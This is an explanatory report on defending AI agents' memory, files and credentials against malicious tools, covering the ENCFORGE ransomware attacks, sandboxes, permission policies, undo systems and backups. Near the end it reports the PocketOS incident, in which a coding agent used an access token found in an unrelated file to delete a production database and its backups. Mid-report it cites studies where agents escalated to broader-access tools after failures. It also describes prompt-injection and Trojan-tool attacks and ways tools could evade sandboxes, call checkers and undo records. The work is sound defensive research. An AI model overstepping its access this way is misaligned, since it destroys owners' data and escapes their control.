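Clark told CyberScoop on 6 July that Sysdig had seen no operations against other victims. The second report described none either. Clark sees a label in the ENCFORGE command as a sign of a wider campaign, because it seems to number the machine as one of a series. But an operator with only one target might have used the same label. The Hacker News asked Sysdig about the scale of the campaign but had not received an answer when it published.

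According to Brandefense's *Agentic Ransomware* (2026), a security company's analysis updated in October, no government agency or independent authority had confirmed the first attack. All the technical evidence for both attacks still comes from Sysdig, but other companies can check part of the second report. Sysdig published enough identifying details of ENCFORGE for them to search for it on their customers' machines.

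Sysdig's claim that the same operator carried out both attacks looks sound. Both ransom notes contain the same email address. Sysdig had already published that address, so an imitator could have copied it, but victims' replies would then have gone to the original operator. The two reports also list the same source IP address. This evidence is weaker by itself, because criminals rent and share servers, but it would have been harder for an imitator to copy.

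### Whether an encrypted model can be restored

Clark writes near the start of the second report that encrypted model files "cannot be restored" and that rebuilding a production model costs $75,000 to $500,000. By the end he softens "cannot" to "often cannot". The absolute version is wrong by his own account, since he also explains what happens when an organisation restores a model from a backup and recommends keeping offline snapshots (saved earlier copies) of models. A model is a file or a set of files, so an intact copy works exactly as the original did.

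His better argument is about the time since the last copy. A restored backup is only as recent as the day someone made it, and the owner may have done weeks or months of further training since then. The cost of an attack therefore depends on how often the owner makes copies. If a model costs C to build over T weeks, and the work is spread evenly, losing the last g weeks costs roughly

C × g / T

If a model took 12 weeks and $500,000 to train, an owner with weekly copies would lose at most about $42,000 of work. At Clark's lower figure of $75,000, the loss would be at most about $6,300. These illustrations assume that training costs are spread evenly, which they rarely are, but only an owner with no usable copy would lose the full amount.

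The argument about stale backups also fits finished models poorly. Unlike a customer database, which changes constantly, a model's files stay the same once training ends, so a copy made then stays current until the owner trains a new version. Large models take a lot of storage, but fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on the owner's data) often produces only a small additional file, and the owner of a fine-tuned open-weight model can usually download the original again. The argument fits better when a company retrains a model every week, because each backup is soon out of date.

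The estimate is difficult to check. Clark bases it on current cloud computing prices, several training runs and the engineers' time, but does not give the number of runs or hours. The estimate includes the experiments needed to reach a good result. A team that had kept its notes and settings would not have to repeat the failed experiments, so rebuilding should cost less than building did. That saving would disappear if the settings were also on the encrypted disk.

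The cost could also be higher than Clark's range. He points out that organisations commonly store training data on the same machine as the model and would have to reconstruct it before training anything. He does not give a separate figure for that work or mention income lost while the model is unavailable. A company with several models on one disk could lose them all in a single run, although it could probably share some of the rebuilding work between them.

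Clark gives less evidence for his warning that the ransom could cost millions. The ransom note text he reproduces from the two attacks contains no price, and he does not report that anyone negotiated or paid.

SC Media's *JADEPUFFER agentic ransomware returns, targets AI assets with ENCFORGE payload* describes the harm as limited to organisations without up-to-date backups. That is fairer than claiming that models cannot be restored. The article quotes Diana Kelley, the security chief of Noma Security, who sees an important shift in what attackers target, but one program on one server that was probably a decoy is weak evidence for a shift. She is more convincing when she advises organisations to prepare to recover models, training and evaluation data, vector stores and the records that show where they came from.

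Her list doesn't include agent memory, which many owners would find harder to lose. An agent that uses a commercial model over the internet has no model files for ENCFORGE to encrypt, but it can lose its notes about a user, and training a model again would not recreate them.

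## Access controls that limit what a tool can destroy

An access control refuses certain operations, such as writing to a folder, whatever the purpose of the program that attempts them. It can therefore block a destructive tool without recognising its code. Scanners have to recognise the code, and they often fail. The underlying rule is least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 and which gives each program only the access its job requires. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), companies settled for permissions by job role because nobody could reissue a person's permissions for every task.

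MCP has no central layer that enforces access controls. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) contrasts it with Android, where the operating system checks every app's access to the camera or location. Each MCP server's developer decides what to check, and some check nothing. These checks don't protect against a malicious server, because the attacker writes them. The control has to be outside the tool, in the operating system, the database or the software that starts the tool.

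### Accounts, containers and folders

Encrypting a file in place requires permission to read and overwrite it, but not to delete it. On Linux and macOS, permission to delete generally comes from the folder that contains the file. A tool can therefore delete a read-only file from a folder it can write to. It can also empty a writable file that it has no right to delete. A local tool normally runs as the user and can change the permissions on the user's files, so marking a memory file read-only offers little protection.

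OpenClaw recommends strict permissions for its state directory, but these don't stop a tool that runs as the directory's owner. If each tool runs under its own account, the same permissions prevent it from deleting, overwriting or encrypting the files there.

A container can limit a tool to the folders that the owner attaches. If the owner attaches a knowledge base as read-only, the tool can search the documents but not change them. A separate program that the tool cannot control can then add documents and rebuild the vector index. Giving the tool write access to only one folder limits the damage to that folder, but the tool can still destroy anything inside it.

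*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends running every MCP server in a container or virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) and letting it write only to named folders. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) built a similar system in *AgentBound*. Each server comes with a manifest listing the kinds of access it needs, and the user approves particular folders and web addresses when the server starts.

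Their example is a poisoned tool description that contains an instruction to erase the contents of every file the model reads. The file server has read-only access to the code folder, so it can't overwrite the files there. The task also requires the server to have write access to a README file, so that file would remain exposed.

AgentBound's list of permissions separates deleting from writing, but allows an implementation to merge the two. Its own implementation merges them, attaching folders as either read-only or read-write. Separating the two permissions would do little against encryption, because a tool with write access can encrypt files without permission to delete them.

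The containers added roughly 0.1 to 0.4 seconds to a server's start and less than a millisecond to each operation, so speed is a weak reason not to use them. But they don't stop every attack. In one test, an SQL injection, which is input that a database runs as a command, got past AgentBound because the server had a legitimate need for database access. A flaw in Docker, the container software, could also let a tool escape its container.

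### MCP's guidance and Claude Code's sandbox

The Model Context Protocol's *security best practices* (2025) warns that attackers or bugs in local servers could cause irrecoverable data loss. A client that offers one-click setup must show the full launch command and get the user's approval, but the command reveals little about the code that will run. Running the server in a sandbox with minimal privileges is only recommended, so a client can meet the requirements and still give a server access to all the user's files.

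Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not cover third-party MCP servers, so turning it on does not contain an untrusted one. The sandbox restricts the shell commands (text instructions to the operating system) that the agent runs and any programs those commands start. Anthropic states that local MCP servers "run with your full access". The sandbox is off by default and unavailable on native Windows.

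By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets shell commands write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds, but lets them read most of the computer, including credential files. Claude Code's memory notes are normally outside the writable folders, but the project's documents are inside them, so a sandboxed command can delete those documents. In the project's Git folder, which stores earlier versions, the sandbox protects the configuration and the scripts that Git runs automatically, but its list of protected files does not include the saved versions.

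If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may also retry it outside. The user often sees a prompt first, but a standing rule that approves the command also approves the retry. If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands with no sandbox. Owners can prevent both in the settings.

Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* says the owner can sandbox MCP servers by running the whole of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime, a separate package that Anthropic still calls a beta research preview. With the runtime, Claude Code needs write access to the project and to its own settings folder, which by default also holds the memory notes. Unless the owner adds narrower limits, every MCP server in the same sandbox shares that access and can delete the memory notes, although the sandbox still protects the rest of the computer.

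The owner can instead use the runtime to start an individual MCP server with its own limits. By default, the runtime blocks network access and allows writes only to a few paths it needs. This setup is much closer to the separate container that Bühler and colleagues give each server.

### Database roles and append-only storage

A database with user accounts can control access to individual records, which file permissions cannot do. PostgreSQL has separate rights for reading, inserting, updating and deleting records. A table's owner can always drop the whole table, and nobody can revoke that right without changing the owner. If the agent's software created its tables under its everyday account, that account can drop them. An administrator should transfer ownership to a different account before restricting the agent's account.

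An account that has lost the rights to delete and drop may still have the right to update. That was all TrendAI's agent needed to encrypt customers' addresses once the encryption extension was enabled. An account that can only read and insert is much safer because it makes the table append-only, so a tool can add records but cannot change or remove existing ones.

On Linux, an administrator can get a similar effect for text files by marking them append-only. Programs can then add lines at the end of a file but cannot overwrite, rename or delete it, and only an administrator can remove the mark. This suits a log of daily notes, but many editors would be unable to save changes to the file because they write a new copy and replace the old one with it.

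SQLite has no user accounts to restrict, so to make an agent's SQLite memory append-only, the owner would have to move the file to another account and run a small service there that accepts only new entries. The tool must not have access to that account, or it could destroy the old entries along with the new, as happened in the first JADEPUFFER attack.

### Services that use credentials for a tool

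A tool that receives a key can copy it, and a tool that can write to the credential store can delete it. A credential broker avoids both risks by keeping the key from the tool and adding it to the tool's requests.

Claude Code can keep real keys out of sandboxed shell commands. The command receives a placeholder, and a proxy (a program that relays network traffic) replaces it with the real key on requests to permitted hosts. Unless the owner lists the hosts for a particular key, the proxy inserts it in requests to every permitted host. On macOS, this works for keys in the program's environment, but the sandbox blocks credential files instead of substituting placeholders. MCP servers run outside the sandbox, so this protection doesn't cover them. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, a proxy outside the virtual machine holds the user's GitHub token, and programs inside the machine get credentials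 with narrower access.

A broker protects the key but not the data it unlocks, because it may add a valid key to a tool's request to delete every record in a hosted database. The broker therefore needs limits on what each tool may request. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of MCP security, describes tokens that carry specific rights, such as read-only access, and a gate that checks those rights at every call. It also recommends short-lived credentials. These give a thief less time to use a stolen credential, but a tool can still delete a table before its credential expires.

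*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* proposes calculating each task's permissions from its text and withholding every credential the task does not need. It argues that nobody can misuse an absent credential, however capable the agent is. This holds as long as the credential is not available elsewhere, but a local tool with access to the user's files might find another copy in a .env file.

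### Progent and the limits of checking calls

While the controls described so far restrict programs, *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts the calls that an agent makes to its tools. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its inputs. For example, a policy for clearing out temporary files could allow a deletion tool only on paths inside the temporary folder.

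Before each call, Progent applies the matching "forbid" rules first and then the "allow" rules. It blocks any call that no rule allows. It can then stop the agent, ask the user or return an error so that the agent tries something else. The check doesn't use a language model, so an injected instruction cannot override it.

A language model does write the policy. It starts from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside text, and may propose changes as the agent learns more. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only when

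A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

meaning that the new policy allows nothing the old one did not. A solver, a program that decides questions of formal logic, checks this condition. Any expansion needs approval, which can come from a person or from a setting chosen in advance.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of prompt-injection attacks, with GPT-4o both running the agent and writing the policies. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the success rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. In these runs, the researchers approved every policy expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. The initial policy, which is based on the user's request, provided most of the protection on AgentDojo, reducing the rate to 2.5% on its own. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy updates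 were expansions, which suggests that the review would not be very burdensome.

Shi and colleagues report that Progent maintained task completion rates or reduced them marginally when there was no attack. Agents completed more tasks when policies could expand than when they were fixed at the start. The AgentDojo tasks involve banking, travel, Slack and office work, so the results provide little evidence about an agent that maintains its own memory for months.

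Progent checks each tool call but does not inspect the tool's code. An agent calls a Trojan with an ordinary request for its advertised job, which a good policy should allow. Progent can stop the agent from calling a tool unrelated to the task. But on ASB, most remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, and a Trojan's author would aim for that resemblance.

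*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for depending on correct policies and warns that malicious tool results could loosen them during an update. The solver now partly addresses the second problem because a looser policy needs approval, but this doesn't help a user who approves everything.

Later systems also check tool calls before running them. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that the Open Agent Passport cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to 0% under a strict policy, provided that nobody had compromised the enforcement software. That condition may not hold against a malicious local tool, which may be able to edit the policy or shut down the checker if both run under the same account. Checking calls therefore works best when each tool also has its own account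 or container.

### Which attacks remain possible

The table covers each control on its own, for the case where the harmful code is inside a local tool and the owner has set up the control correctly.

| Control | File deletion | Record deletion | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account or container with no access to the agent's data | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Write access to one folder only | Possible in that folder | Possible if the database file is there | Possible in that folder |
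| Read-only access to the knowledge base | Blocked there | Blocked there | Blocked there |
| Database role with update but no delete or drop rights | Possible for files outside the database | Blocked, but the tool can blank records | Possible |
| Append-only memory | Blocked for the memory | Blocked for existing records | Blocked for existing records |
| Credential broker | Possible, except for the broker's keys | Possible if the tool can reach the database or the broker permits it | Possible, except for the broker's keys |
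| Progent | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Claude Code's built-in sandbox | Possible | Possible | Possible |

Progent and the built-in sandbox work much better when the harmful instruction comes from text the agent has read. Progent can then block the call to a deletion tool, and the sandbox can stop a shell command from changing files outside the permitted folders.

### A tool that has to change the memory

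A memory tool can't work with read-only access because it has to add, correct and sometimes remove notes. If the owner runs it in a container with write access to the memory folder, the container protects everything else, but the tool can still delete or encrypt the notes, which are the hardest data to replace.

Limits on file access do not protect data that a tool must change to do its work. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) describes a program that works out the narrowest file access an MCP tool needs. For example, a tool that prepares changes in Git needs write access to the repository's index and object database. Even a correct policy would still let the tool damage both.

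Append-only storage is the best available protection for an agent's memory. Correcting a note adds a new version, and deleting a note adds an entry that hides it. The agent reads only the latest state. A malicious tool can still hide every note or add false ones, but the owner can recover the earlier state by ignoring everything added after a certain time. Text takes little space, and a hundred one-kilobyte entries a day come to about 37 megabytes a year. The owner still needs to limit the total so that a tool can't fill the disk.

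Hiding a note is not enough when a user asks an agent to forget a medical diagnosis, because the note is still on the disk. A company that runs agents for customers in the European Union may also have to erase personal data on request. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires this "without undue delay" where the right to erasure applies. It exempts purely personal use, but someone running an agent at home may want the diagnosis erased just as much.

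One solution is to let the memory tool request deletions but not carry them out. A separate program, running under an account the tool cannot use, asks the user directly to confirm and then deletes the note. A malicious tool could still request the deletion of every note, but the user would see the list first. A delay of a few days would give the user time to notice a mistake, though a company would have to keep the delay within any legal deadline for deleting data.

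A service with many users can instead encrypt each user's records with a separate key and destroy the key when that user asks for erasure. This also makes old copies of the records unreadable, if no copy of the key survives. But a tool that destroyed only the keys would make everyone's records unreadable at once, so the keys would need stronger protection than the records. For a personal agent, a separate deletion program is simpler and doesn't add this risk.

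### Do precise policies break useful tools?

Critics of fine-grained permissions object, with good evidence, that people cannot write them accurately and that mistakes stop legitimate work. Bühler and colleagues had two experts write manifests by hand for 48 popular servers, which took about 20 minutes each. Automatically generated manifests matched 28 of these exactly. In the other 20, most of the differences were permissions the generator had left out, the type of error that stops a tool from working.

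Strict access controls can also block legitimate work. In *SkillScope* (2026), agents could complete only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks under one way of restricting skills. Overly strict rules may also lead agents to use more powerful tools. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models and found that failures led many of them to switch to tools with broader access than the task required. A policy that blocks a narrow tool but leaves a broad one available could therefore increase the risk. Claude Code's option to retry a failed command outside the sandbox creates a similar risk.

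The main reply is that software can write much of the policy and test it. SkillScope's own method preserved all 249 tasks, but gave equivalent output in only 236. The program in *My Credentials, Please* has a model draft the file limits, adds what the tool needs to run, and makes a harmless call to check that the tool still works. This check would catch a policy that disables the tool altogether, but might miss one that blocks only some legitimate uses.

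Bühler and colleagues sent generated manifests to the developers of 96 servers, and 71 never replied. Of the 21 who reached a verdict, 17 accepted the manifest as correct, so the reported accuracy of 80.9% rests on a small sample. Developers who answer such messages may also maintain their projects better than most, which would make the sample unrepresentative.

The objection is strongest against policies that try to specify every permitted action, but protecting an agent's memory doesn't require that much precision. Only 49.3% of the manifests generated for 296 popular servers listed file writing as a need. If those manifests are roughly right, an owner could deny file writing to about half of the servers without breaking them. The owner could restrict many of the rest to writing in a folder that contains none of the agent's memory, documents or credentials. Detailed rules would then be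 necessary mainly for memory tools, file managers and database tools, which are few enough to review by hand.

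## Undo systems for agents' files and state

A memory tool needs permission to change the notes it maintains, so access controls cannot fully protect those notes. An undo system lets the tool make changes but keeps enough of the earlier state to reverse them. Researchers published several such systems for agents in 2026, mostly to undo agents' own mistakes. A malicious tool is harder to handle because it may also attack the undo system.

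Agents' mistakes alone cause a lot of damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In cases where the outcome for the data was known, 40% of the losses were partly or wholly permanent and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. Prompt injection played a part in only 21 reports. In one case, an agent installing an MCP server corrupted the user's settings file and then deleted it, losing the settings and access tokens for every server.

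Git is of limited help in restoring agents' files. It doesn't track files outside the project or files it has been told to ignore, which often include .env files. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete.

### How YoloFS holds changes back

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that sits between an agent's commands and the computer's ordinary filesystem. A command running inside YoloFS can read and change files as if it were using the normal disk, but YoloFS holds the changes in a separate storage area, which is called staging. The real files stay as they were until the user reviews the session and commits the changes. The user can also abort, which discards all the changes, but the agent can neither commit nor abort.

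YoloFS keeps a map of where the current contents of each changed path are. A path can point to a staged file, to a place on the real disk, or to nothing. When a command deletes a file, YoloFS points the path to nothing and leaves the real file alone. YoloFS copies a real file into the storage area only when a command opens it for writing, and the command then changes the copy. This is called copy-on-write. A tool that encrypts a memory file inside YoloFS therefore encrypts a copy.

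YoloFS uses the same principle for snapshots. It records every change to the map in a journal and, by default, adds a marker after each command to serve as a snapshot. Each staged file has a number showing which marker it follows. If a later command opens an older staged file for writing, YoloFS creates a new version and keeps the old one. Taking a snapshot therefore adds almost no overhead until files change.

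YoloFS returns to an earlier state by replaying the journal entries that led to the chosen marker to rebuild the map. Zhong and colleagues call this "travel". If one command edits a note and the next deletes it, the agent can recover the edited note by traveling to the marker between them. YoloFS keeps the journal entry for the deletion, so the user can still see what happened, and an agent that went back by mistake can go forward again.

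Copying whole files suits short text notes better than large databases. If an agent's SQLite file is 500 megabytes and each of 20 commands adds one record, saving a full copy each time could take up about 10 gigabytes.

Undo cannot help once a program has read a secret, so YoloFS also lets the user set rules for each path. If a program tries to open a file that no rule covers, YoloFS can pause the program and ask the user before the file is opened.

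### What the YoloFS tests showed

Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command, such as a code formatter, also did hidden damage. The commands deleted source files, emptied data files or reset settings. Three were compiled programs with no source code for the agent to read. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in the eleventh. With YoloFS, which showed it a list of changed files after each command, it noticed and undid the damage in eight tasks without being prompted to look for it.

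In the other three tasks, the agent accepted the damage as part of the job, but the real files were safe until the user committed the changes. In one of these tasks, which resembles an attack on an agent's credentials, a setup script overwrote the project's .env file, and Claude judged the new contents "safe and expected for a dependency installation". Someone writing a Trojan tool would try to make the damage look just as ordinary.

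Eleven tasks are too few for a precise estimate, since eight successes are compatible with a true rate from about 39% to 94%. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to notice. One missing note among hundreds would be harder to notice in a folder that changes every day.

Like malicious tools, these programs concealed what they did, but none encrypted files, tried to escape from YoloFS or attacked its saved versions. The tests show that an agent can often recognise damage when it sees a list of changes, but they provide no evidence about a tool written to defeat YoloFS.

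YoloFS did little to slow or interrupt ordinary work. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and it made an average of 0.4 requests to the user per task, down from 0.9. YoloFS read and wrote a large staged file at speeds within 2% of those of Ext4, a standard Linux filesystem. In a longer test based on real work on the Linux kernel, the only noticeable delay was an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files.

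### One deleted memory file, inside and outside YoloFS

A malicious tool might delete the file where an agent keeps its long-term notes. In the first scenario, the agent runs the tool as a command inside YoloFS, and the user has allowed access to the memory folder.

1. The tool asks the operating system to delete the file. YoloFS points the path to nothing and records the deletion in the journal. The real file is unchanged.
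2. When the command ends, YoloFS lists the file as deleted. The agent can travel back to the previous snapshot, and the file reappears.
3. If the agent does nothing, the user sees the deletion in the final review and can abort.
4. If the user commits anyway, YoloFS deletes the real file. It made no copy, because nothing had opened the file for writing.

The commit is therefore the last chance to save the file, so the file's safety depends heavily on the user's review. People are often careless about approvals, and in 80 of the 290 reports, users had let the agent act without asking them. Aborting also discards the session's good work.

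A local MCP server set up in the usual way runs outside YoloFS's protected filesystem. YoloFS works with Claude Code through a hook that sends each of the agent's commands into that filesystem, but Claude Code starts MCP servers separately, when it launches. The same deletion by an MCP server therefore goes straight to the real disk, and YoloFS does not pause the server, stage the change or record it.

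Travelling back does not help in this case, because YoloFS has no copy of a file that has not changed during the session. It reads such a file from the real disk, where the file no longer exists. The notes survive only if a command inside YoloFS edited them earlier in the session, which would have left a staged version. A copy-on-write snapshot is not a backup, because it depends on the original for everything that has not changed.

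A tool outside YoloFS could probably destroy the staged versions too, because YoloFS stores them and the journal on the real disk, where a program running under the user's account may be able to delete them. YoloFS also treats a program as the agent's only if it runs inside the protected filesystem, so a hostile program outside would apparently count as the user's and could commit changes or alter the access rules.

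The owner could avoid much of this by starting the MCP server inside YoloFS, though Zhong and colleagues did not test this. Running the server there might also weaken the snapshots. YoloFS checks whether a file needs a new version when a program opens it, but a server can keep a database open for hours, so its later writes might change a version that an earlier snapshot relies on.

### AgentRewind: restoring the files and the conversation

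YoloFS restores files but leaves the agent's conversation as it was. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, restore both, because an agent that has made a mistake may be misled by its own earlier reasoning as well as by the damaged files. At each decision t, their system records a checkpoint

d_t = (c_t, s_t)

where c_t is the conversation the model has seen and s_t is the state of the agent's working folder. The agent can ask for a list of earlier checkpoints and choose one. AgentRewind then restores the folder, cuts the conversation back to the same point and adds a short note, written by the agent, about what went wrong. It takes the earlier replies and results from a log, so it does not run the old commands again.

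AgentRewind saves the working folder to a Git repository outside that folder after every model reply and tool call. To restore a checkpoint, it compares the folder with the saved version, removes files added since and puts back those that were changed or deleted.

Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on 82 long engineering tasks. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of them when it carried on after a failure, 78.0% when it restarted with notes on its earlier attempts, and 87.8% with AgentRewind. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini completed 33.7% when it carried on, 43.1% when it restarted, and 51.2% with AgentRewind, but the difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

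When the researchers restored the conversation but not the files, the two no longer matched, and GPT-5.4 completed 43.9% of the tasks, well below its result with no rewinding. An owner who restores an agent's notes but not the index it uses to search them, or the reverse, could have a similar problem.

One of the tasks shows why an agent should not recreate lost data. The agent had to preserve six deliberately faulty image files, but it ran a program with the wrong setting and overwrote them. Without an undo system, it made new faulty files that behaved correctly but did not match the originals, and failed the task. With AgentRewind, it recovered the originals and ran the program again with the right setting. An agent that rewrites its lost notes from what it can infer may likewise end up with notes that are plausible but wrong.

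### What AgentRewind leaves out

AgentRewind cannot undo network requests or changes made through outside services, including changes to records in a hosted database. It also cannot restore the state of programs running outside the working folder. It can restore a SQLite file in that folder, though a copy made while another program is writing to the database may be unusable.

AgentRewind also leaves .env files and other secrets inside the folder out of its snapshots, so a deleted credentials file stays deleted after a rewind. This is reasonable, because old keys would otherwise accumulate in the snapshot repository, and an owner can usually replace lost keys. AgentRewind copies Git histories separately if they are in subfolders, but not if the working folder is itself a Git repository. In that case, it restores the project's files but not a history that the agent has rewritten or deleted.

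Whether it covers an agent's memory depends on where the agent keeps its notes. If someone adapted it to OpenClaw, it could cover the memory files in the workspace but not the SQLite files, which are stored elsewhere. It would normally miss Claude Code's notes, which are outside the project folder.

AgentRewind has an advantage over YoloFS when a separate process does the damage. It compares the whole folder before and after each step, so it detects a deletion no matter which program made it. If an MCP server deletes a memory file in the working folder, the previous snapshot still contains a full copy. However, if the agent runs directly on the user's computer, a malicious tool running under the same account could normally delete AgentRewind's snapshot repository along with the memory files.

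All of the tests involved the agent's own errors, and a checker alerted the agent whenever its work failed. An agent would get no comparable alert if a tool removed one of its notes. The agent might also copy an attacker's text into the note it sends back to the earlier checkpoint, in which case a prompt injection would survive the rewind.

### Reversing one change and keeping later ones

Both systems restore an earlier state and discard all later changes. This works well if someone notices the damage within minutes. If a tool deletes notes on Monday and the owner finds out on Friday, going back to Monday also removes four days of good notes.

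Selective undo reverses one change and keeps later valid ones. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies it for agents that modify their own settings, prompts and tools. Before a change, the system saves the old values needed to undo it. A language model writes a recovery program that uses those values, and the system tests the program on many simulated states before accepting the change. For example, if a change raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60, the system saves the 30 and the program restores it. If there was no limit before, the program deletes the new one.

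Sah and colleagues compared EvoUndo with two kinds of snapshot on 300 tasks. In each task, a second, legitimate change followed the first, and the method had to undo the first without disturbing the second. They ran the tasks once with the two changes in different parts of the agent's state and once with both in the same part, such as two entries in the same list.

| Method | Later change elsewhere | Later change in the same part |
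|---|---|---|
| Full snapshot | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Snapshot of only the affected data | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| EvoUndo | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

The full snapshot was bound to score zero, because restoring everything always removes the later change. The snapshot of the affected data is simpler than EvoUndo but did better, and EvoUndo did not succeed on any task where that snapshot failed. Sah and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that EvoUndo may be more useful for things that a program cannot save and put back directly, such as an open network connection, but they have not shown that it does better there.

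Both selective methods did much worse when the later change was in the same part of the state, probably because the saved copy held a whole list, so restoring it also removed the new entry.

In EvoUndo's other experiments, a model produced 478 useful changes in 600 tasks, but the recovery programs for 197 of them (41%) did not work reliably. When the model had only basic recovery operations, it repaired none of the 197 using feedback that identified just the kind of failure and the part of the state affected. It repaired 38 when the feedback also showed exactly which data the program had failed to restore. With added operations for lists, files and other structured data, it repaired 180 using the less detailed feedback. Whether someone can undo a change therefore depends largely on what the system can save and restore, which its designers have to decide before anything goes wrong.

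### Restoring an agent's memory after an attack

These results suggest that an agent's memory is easier to repair when it is stored as many small items rather than one large file. If each note has its own file or database record, the owner can restore the deleted ones without touching the rest. Both selective methods did badly when later changes were in the same place as the damage, as every later addition would be if all the notes were in one file.

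A full snapshot is still valuable because the owner can open it in a separate folder and copy back only what is missing. Restoring it over the current memory would erase anything the agent has added since the snapshot. If an agent had 200 notes at the time of the snapshot, a tool then deleted 40, and the agent later added 15, restoring in place gives 200 notes and loses the 15 new ones, while copying back the 40 deleted notes gives all 215.

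Comparing the old snapshot with the current memory isn't always enough, because some notes may be missing for good reason. The owner also needs a snapshot taken just after the attack. For any note, let B be its state before the attack, A its state just after, and N its state now.

- If A is the same as B, the attack did not touch the note, and the owner should keep N.
- If A differs from B and N is the same as A, the damage is still there, and the owner should restore B.
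- If A differs from B and N differs from A, something has changed the note since the attack, and a person has to decide.

Suppose the user asked the agent on Wednesday to forget a medical diagnosis. The note about it existed both before and after Monday's attack, so the first rule leaves it deleted. Without the second snapshot, the owner might think the attacker deleted it and restore it. The same rules remove false notes that a tool added, since those exist in A but not in B. Frequent snapshots, such as those YoloFS and AgentRewind take after each step, make it much easier to find a pair taken close to the attack.

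The last rule covers a likely case, in which an agent finds its memory file missing, creates a new one under the same name and starts writing in it. Sah and colleagues did not test this, because the later changes in their tests always affected a different item. The owner would have to merge the old and new files by hand. Even if no attacker touched the notes written after the attack, they may be unreliable because the agent wrote them without the information it had lost.

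EvoUndo would be little help against a malicious tool, because it saves the old values before a change that the agent has proposed, and a Trojan deletes data without declaring the change first. In a separate test, EvoUndo detected all 300 undeclared effects, but only within the simulated state that it monitors, which excludes outside processes and services.

### Could a hostile tool delete the saved copies?

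*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a system designed on the assumption that an attacker may already control the agent. A separate program checks every proposed action and carries out only those it approves. Before overwriting or deleting a file, this program saves a copy that the agent cannot alter. By default, it keeps up to 100 copies for up to 30 days.

These protections apply to actions the agent proposes. Parallax checks a call to an MCP tool before passing it on, but the server's own code then runs unchecked. A Trojan that deletes a memory file when it receives a harmless request would probably not trigger a copy. If Parallax discards the oldest copies first when it reaches its limit of 100, an attacker could also push out the copy that mattered by getting 100 trivial changes approved.

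The table compares the four systems for the case where the harmful code is in a local tool.

| Question | YoloFS | AgentRewind | EvoUndo | Parallax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the tests involve? | Commands with hidden damage | The agent's own mistakes | Simulated changes to the agent's state | Hostile actions, mainly to see whether it blocked them |
| Does it cover a tool running as a separate process? | Only if the tool starts inside YoloFS | Yes, for most files in the working folder | No | It checks the call, but not what the tool's code does |
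| Could that tool delete the saved copies? | Probably, from outside | Probably, if it shares the user's account | Depends on where the owner stores them | The agent cannot, but a local tool might |
| Does it cover databases? | SQLite files, but not database servers | SQLite files in the working folder | Not among the data it models | Included in the design, but the described program covers files and settings |

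Even undo systems that cover SQLite files treat each file as a single object. Restoring an earlier copy brings back the deleted records but removes every record added since that copy was made. Changes are also hard to review, because a database appears as modified whether the agent added one note or a tool deleted 300. To catch the deletion, the undo system would have to compare the records themselves.

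The saved copies would be much safer if they were stored under an account that neither the agent nor its tools can use. AgentRewind's repository would suit this, because a separate service could save the working folder without giving the agent access to earlier versions. A tool that gained administrator rights could still destroy everything on the machine, and only an offline or unalterable copy would survive.

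## Backups, reissued credentials and the order of recovery

An undo system on the agent's own machine can be lost along with the data it protects, so the owner also needs a copy stored elsewhere. In April 2026, an agent deleted a company's data and backups in one action, with no attacker involved.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how Cursor, a programming agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's main database and the backups of the volume (virtual disk) that held it.

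According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, the agent ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting a volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could delete anything else. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test environment. A language model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but the other facts show that safeguards were missing.

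Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's side. The token had access to the whole account, the broadest access Railway offers. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that people could change their minds, but the older API that the agent used deleted the volume immediately.

Railway's documentation page *Backups* warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The latest copy that Crane could recover himself was three months old, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover a newer one. Railway then restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

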